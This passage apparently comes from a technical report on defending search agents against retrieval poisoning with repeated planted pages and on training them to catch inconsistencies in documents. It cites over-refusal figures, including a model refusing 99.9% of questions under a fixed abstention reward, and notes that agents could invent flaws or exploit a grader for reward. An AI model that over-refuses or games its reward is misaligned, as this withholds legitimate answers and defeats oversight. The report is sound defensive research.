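| MADAM-RAG | 7.4 | 48.4 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 84.4 |
| Exact-match training | 35.2 | 67.7 | 15.9 | 8.1 | 1.4 |
| EchoSpec | 14.3 | 28.9 | 25.8 | 16.7 | 37.6 |
| EchoSpec with TrustRAG | 13.8 | 12.8 | 29.4 | 19.0 | 36.5 |

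The defensive prompt had no useful effect on this small model, although a specific prompt in *DRNoise* greatly helped GPT-5.4. Removing near-duplicates also failed, probably because the echoes used different words. The filter from *Evidence Laundering*, which looks for pages with the same structure, did no better, leaving deference at 59.4% with eight echoes.

TrustRAG resisted eight echoes better than EchoSpec did, but it was much worse at resisting a single echo, because a lone page has no copies to cluster with. It can also discard good evidence. When the collection contained three extra copies of the true passage, accuracy was 15–16% with TrustRAG and 17–21% without it. In the Flannery example, TrustRAG removed the echoes, but the search had not retrieved the passage about Hearst, so the model abstained.

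The model's own knowledge is an important part of TrustRAG. In one of Zhou and colleagues' tests, with a single poisoned document, the full method reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 13%, while clustering alone reduced it only to 54%. The model could answer 57% of those questions without searching. The method would probably help less with new or obscure facts, which people most need a research agent to find.

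MADAM-RAG showed low deference under one echo mainly because it refused to answer. It abstained on 76% of questions even with no echoes. It may work better with larger models, since Wang and colleagues used it to raise Llama 3.3 70B's score by up to 15.8 points on a test of resistance to misinformation, but they also found that a large gap remained when the support for different answers was uneven.

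None of these defences checks whether a document's own dates or totals agree, so they would all miss the conflicting dates in the ferry evaluation from the previous section. MADAM-RAG's design might be worth adapting, because an agent responsible for a single document could check it thoroughly before joining the debate.

### What produced EchoSpec's gains

EchoSpec's results are poor in absolute terms, though they compare well with the other rows. With eight echoes, the trained agent found the primary passage about a quarter of the time and answered 16.7% of questions correctly. Without echoes, it answered only 27.3% correctly. The questions are hard and the models are small. Larger models would probably score higher, but nobody has tested this method on a leading one.

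Its abstention was also not very selective. The trained Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 37.6% of questions with missing evidence and 27.8% with the evidence intact, which gives a $d'$ (the measure from the previous section) of only about 0.27. After the same training, Llama 3.1 8B did better, with rates of 52.5% and 25.0% and a $d'$ of about 0.74. Some abstentions on answerable questions are sensible, because the agent may have searched and found nothing. On seven ordinary question sets, Search-R1 was wrong on 78% of the questions on which the trained Qwen model abstained.

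The demonstrations and the reinforcement learning were both necessary. Deference under eight echoes was 47.2% with the demonstrations alone and 69.4% with reinforcement learning alone, which was worse than with no training. Removing the penalty for wrong answers left deference almost unchanged at 29.3% and raised the share of correct answers to 19.5%, but it cut abstention when evidence was missing to 20.6%. The penalty therefore mainly reduced guessing.

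The larger teacher also mattered. When the 7-billion-parameter model produced its own demonstrations with the notes, deference fell only to 51.5%. This could be a problem for a developer training the strongest available model, which has no stronger model to learn from.

More searching does not fully explain the improvement. A version of Search-R1 forced to make at least three searches found the primary passage 29.5% of the time, slightly more often than EchoSpec, but its deference was still 55.5%. *EchoSpec* attributes most of the original failure to missing evidence, because agents that retrieved the primary passage followed the echoes much less often. Some of that difference may be because the passage is easier to find for easy questions. The forced-search result shows that an agent also has to learn what to search for and how to use what it finds.

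The agent partly learned to recognize the training echoes. Deference was 19.0% when the model that wrote the training echoes also wrote the test echoes, and 38.8% when a different model, Phi-4, wrote the test echoes. The gap was widest when the agent missed the primary passage (31.9% against 57.0%), so familiar phrasing apparently helped it abstain or choose another answer.

### Learning to abstain and to declare a source

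Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, adjust the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. In their method, AWA-RL, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The researchers first measure the probability $p$ that the model answers the question correctly, treating anything below 5% as 5%. Abstaining then earns

$$1 - p^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a "courage" setting and 0.2 worked best. If the model usually gets a question right half of the time, abstaining earns only 0.13, so answering is better. If it succeeds 5% of the time, abstaining earns 0.45 and is better. The two are equal at a success rate of about 25%. A further adjustment lowers the reward when the model abstains more often than expected and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

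With this reward, 66.2% of the answers the model gave were right, compared with 55.9% when abstaining earned nothing. The share of all questions it answered correctly fell only slightly, from 55.2% to 52.9%. A fixed reward was harder to manage. When a model started without demonstrations, a reward of 0.05 for abstaining led it to refuse 99.9% of questions. Such a model is rarely right at first, so it earns more by abstaining than by searching. Adding unanswerable questions instead produced either too many refusals or almost none, depending on whether the model had seen demonstrations.

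AWA-RL did not protect against echoes. On *EchoSpec*'s test, the released agent's deference was 58.6% under eight echoes, and it never abstained when the evidence was missing. It had run out of searches in many of those cases, but doubling its search limit to eight raised abstention only to about 0.5%. Apparently, learning to judge how difficult a question is does not by itself enable an agent to judge source quality.

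Zhang and colleagues' paper also contains an apparent contradiction that would be useful in training. The reported improvement in a combined score is 2.9% in the abstract but 5.2% in the introduction. Both figures are defensible, because the score rose from 0.556 to 0.585, which is an increase of 2.9 percentage points, or 5.2% in relative terms. An agent that learned to flag every such mismatch would raise many false alarms.

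*SOAR* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different failure, in which an agent makes up evidence. It separates what a search returns from what the model remembers. For each query, the model writes down what it remembers without seeing its earlier reasoning, then sees what it wrote next to the search results. It must declare which of the two its answer relies on, and it earns a reward if the answer matches that source.

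A language model judged how often the agents' reasoning lacked support in the information they had. The rate was 16.08% for Search-R1 and 4.05% for SOAR. Showing the two sources separately, without the extra reward, reduced it to 6.75%. When Huang and colleagues replaced the correct evidence with misleading text in 5% of the training examples, average accuracy fell by 1.9 points for SOAR and 3.9 points for Search-R1.

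However, an agent that faithfully repeated a forged document would pass SOAR's source check. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested deliberate misinformation. SOAR could still help with internal inconsistencies by showing which document an answer depends on, so that another step can check that document.

Training can also include a review step. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, have the model review its search in a fresh context, list which parts of the question are unresolved, and search again if anything is missing. The reward is positive if the final answer is right after the review, and strongly negative if the review turns a right answer into a wrong one. Without any review at test time, the trained model averaged 42.9% across ten tests, compared with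 34.5% for the best competing agent. The tests used ordinary questions with no planted falsehoods, but the model could also check during its review whether the main sources contradict themselves.

### Rewarding an agent for identifying the problem

*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) is the closest precedent for training on inconsistencies. It trained a 3-billion-parameter model to explain why a question has no answer, using questions with missing information, false premises or internal contradictions. The model saw each question in full and did not search. On an unanswerable question, it earned 0.3 points for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly identifying why the question couldn't be answered. It lost a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

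Before training, the model refused 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and correctly explained the problem in 0.6%. After training, it refused 68.1% and correctly explained the problem in 55.1%. False refusals rose from 18.8% to 20.4%. When the model was trained without a penalty for false refusals, they rose to 36.2%, so the penalty prevented most of the increase.

Including unanswerable questions in training still led to a smaller gain on answerable ones. When Liang and colleagues trained the model without unanswerable questions, it got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, compared with 57.2% for the full method. The original model scored 48.8%, so comparing the full method only with that model would have hidden the loss.

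Examples in the prompt also worked well. Given five worked examples, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters identified the problem in 60.1% of unanswerable questions, more than the small trained model did, but its false refusals rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. A few good examples are therefore worth trying before training, especially with a strong model that already finds inconsistencies when asked.

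### A proposed recipe for internal inconsistencies

The following recipe combines EchoSpec's changes to the collection with Abstain-R1's reward for explaining a problem. Each training pair puts a flawed document and its clean version into the same ordinary research task, as in the previous section's test.

| Flaw | Flawed version | Clean twin | Required for full reward | Variant saved for testing |
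|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched dates | A report dated 10 May covers a period ending in June | The period ends in April | Quote both dates and avoid relying on the affected figure | A weekday that doesn't match its date |
| Unverifiable hash | A memo prints a hash but supplies no file | The memo links to a file that produces the hash | State that nobody can check the hash, and don't count it as support | A file that produces a different hash |
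| Circular citation | Two pages cite each other | One of them cites an independent record instead | Identify the loop and the lack of independent support | A loop of three or more pages |

The user might ask whether a leaked memo is authentic, so that the hash matters to the answer. Each date should appear about equally often in the training set's flawed and clean documents. Otherwise the agent could learn to treat "June" as suspicious without comparing anything.

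The developer should also include documents that look flawed but have a good explanation, such as a report that mentions an event after its publication date but has a dated revision note, or one with two percentages that differ because one is relative. The developer should score these with the clean twins. They teach the agent to look for an explanation before it gives a warning.

A capable model would write the demonstrations with the help of a temporary note giving the location of the two conflicting passages. A program would keep only attempts in which the model opens the document during the task, quotes both passages correctly and doesn't mention the note. Demonstrations on the clean twins are just as necessary, because the smaller model needs examples of normal reports without a warning.

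The reward in the second stage would depend on how the agent handles the affected claim:

| What the report does | Flawed version | Clean twin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives a warning and quotes the conflicting passages | $+1$ | $-\mu$ |
| Leaves the claim out without a warning | $0$ | $0$ |
| States the claim as fact | $-\lambda$ | $+1$ |

A warning about the wrong passages would cost $\mu$ in either version. If the agent believes that a suspected flaw is real with probability $p$, the expected reward is $p-(1-p)\mu$ for a warning and $(1-p)-p\lambda$ for stating the claim. When $\lambda\mu$ is greater than 1, the best policy is to

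- state the claim if $p < 1/(1+\lambda)$,
- give a warning if $p > \mu/(1+\mu)$,
- leave the claim out if $p$ is in between.

With $\lambda = 1$ and $\mu = 3$, the agent should state the claim if it estimates the chance that the claim is wrong at below 50%, give a warning if the estimate is above 75%, and otherwise leave the claim out. Raising $\mu$ makes the agent less likely to warn, and raising $\lambda$ makes it less likely to repeat a doubtful claim. The developer should group attempts at the flawed version separately from attempts at the clean twin, then subtract each group's mean from its rewards without dividing by the standard deviation.

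If half of the training documents are flawed, the agent may learn to expect flaws at that rate and trust its suspicions too much in real use, where flaws are rarer. The later part of training should therefore contain mostly clean documents, even though the agent learns less about flaws from each one.

The agent could earn a small bonus for having both conflicting passages in view, running the hash tool or opening the pages in a citation loop. As in EchoSpec, the bonus should not depend on the agent's verdict, so that the agent has no reason to invent a flaw. The agent should earn the same bonus for the same checks on the clean twin, and the total bonus should be capped to discourage endless checking.

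*A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces questions the model always or never gets right, since these teach it nothing. Early in training, this would concentrate effort on flaws the agent sometimes notices.

Programs can score most of these answers because the developer knows where the flaws are. Real citation networks are harder to score. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* trains models to judge whether an agent's sources are independent and whether it handles conflicts properly. Training with these judgements as the only reward raised a model's average grade from 2.83 to 4.19. The model answered from fixed search results, and an independent judge graded the answers. A similar grader might extend the training to real pages,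 although the agent could learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

### How to tell whether the training failed

The developer should compare the trained agent with the original model and with a model that had the same amount of training on clean documents only. The second comparison shows whether a change comes from the flawed documents or from extra practice at research. Each likely failure has its own measurement:

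| Failure | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The agent flags everything | False alarms on clean twins and on documents with an innocent explanation |
| It learns the generator's style | A drop in $d'$ on the same flaws in documents by other models or people |
| It misses new kinds of flaw | No improvement over the original model on flaw types absent from training |
| It loses ordinary research skill | Lower accuracy on ordinary tasks than the model trained on clean documents |

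The variants the recipe saves for testing differ only slightly from the training examples. The developer should therefore also keep some whole categories of inconsistency out of training, such as totals that don't match their parts, impossible averages, and sample sizes that differ between text and table. If the agent improves on mismatched dates but not on these, it has learned a useful way to check dates but not a general habit of comparing passages.

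*FLAWS* starts with a paper's main claims and has a model insert an error that undermines each one. This avoids relying on a fixed list of flaws, which would have gaps. However, the model may edit several passages to make the error fit the rest of the paper, which can remove the contradiction an agent needs to find. A developer who borrows this method should leave at least one conflicting passage unchanged.

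Planted errors may also be a poor substitute for natural ones. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct their own reasoning. A fifth of the training examples contained between one and four planted errors, each followed by a marker acknowledging the error and then the correct step. As the title indicates, this did not produce self-correction. Errors in a model's reasoning differ from errors in a document, but an agent trained on planted document errors could similarly fail to catch natural ones.

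Published corrections could provide a more realistic final test of whether the agent notices errors that nobody planted. When a journal corrects a table that contradicted the text, the original article contains a natural error and the corrected version is nearly the same document without it. These pairs would need careful selection, because a correction may change several things at once and the agent may already know about it.
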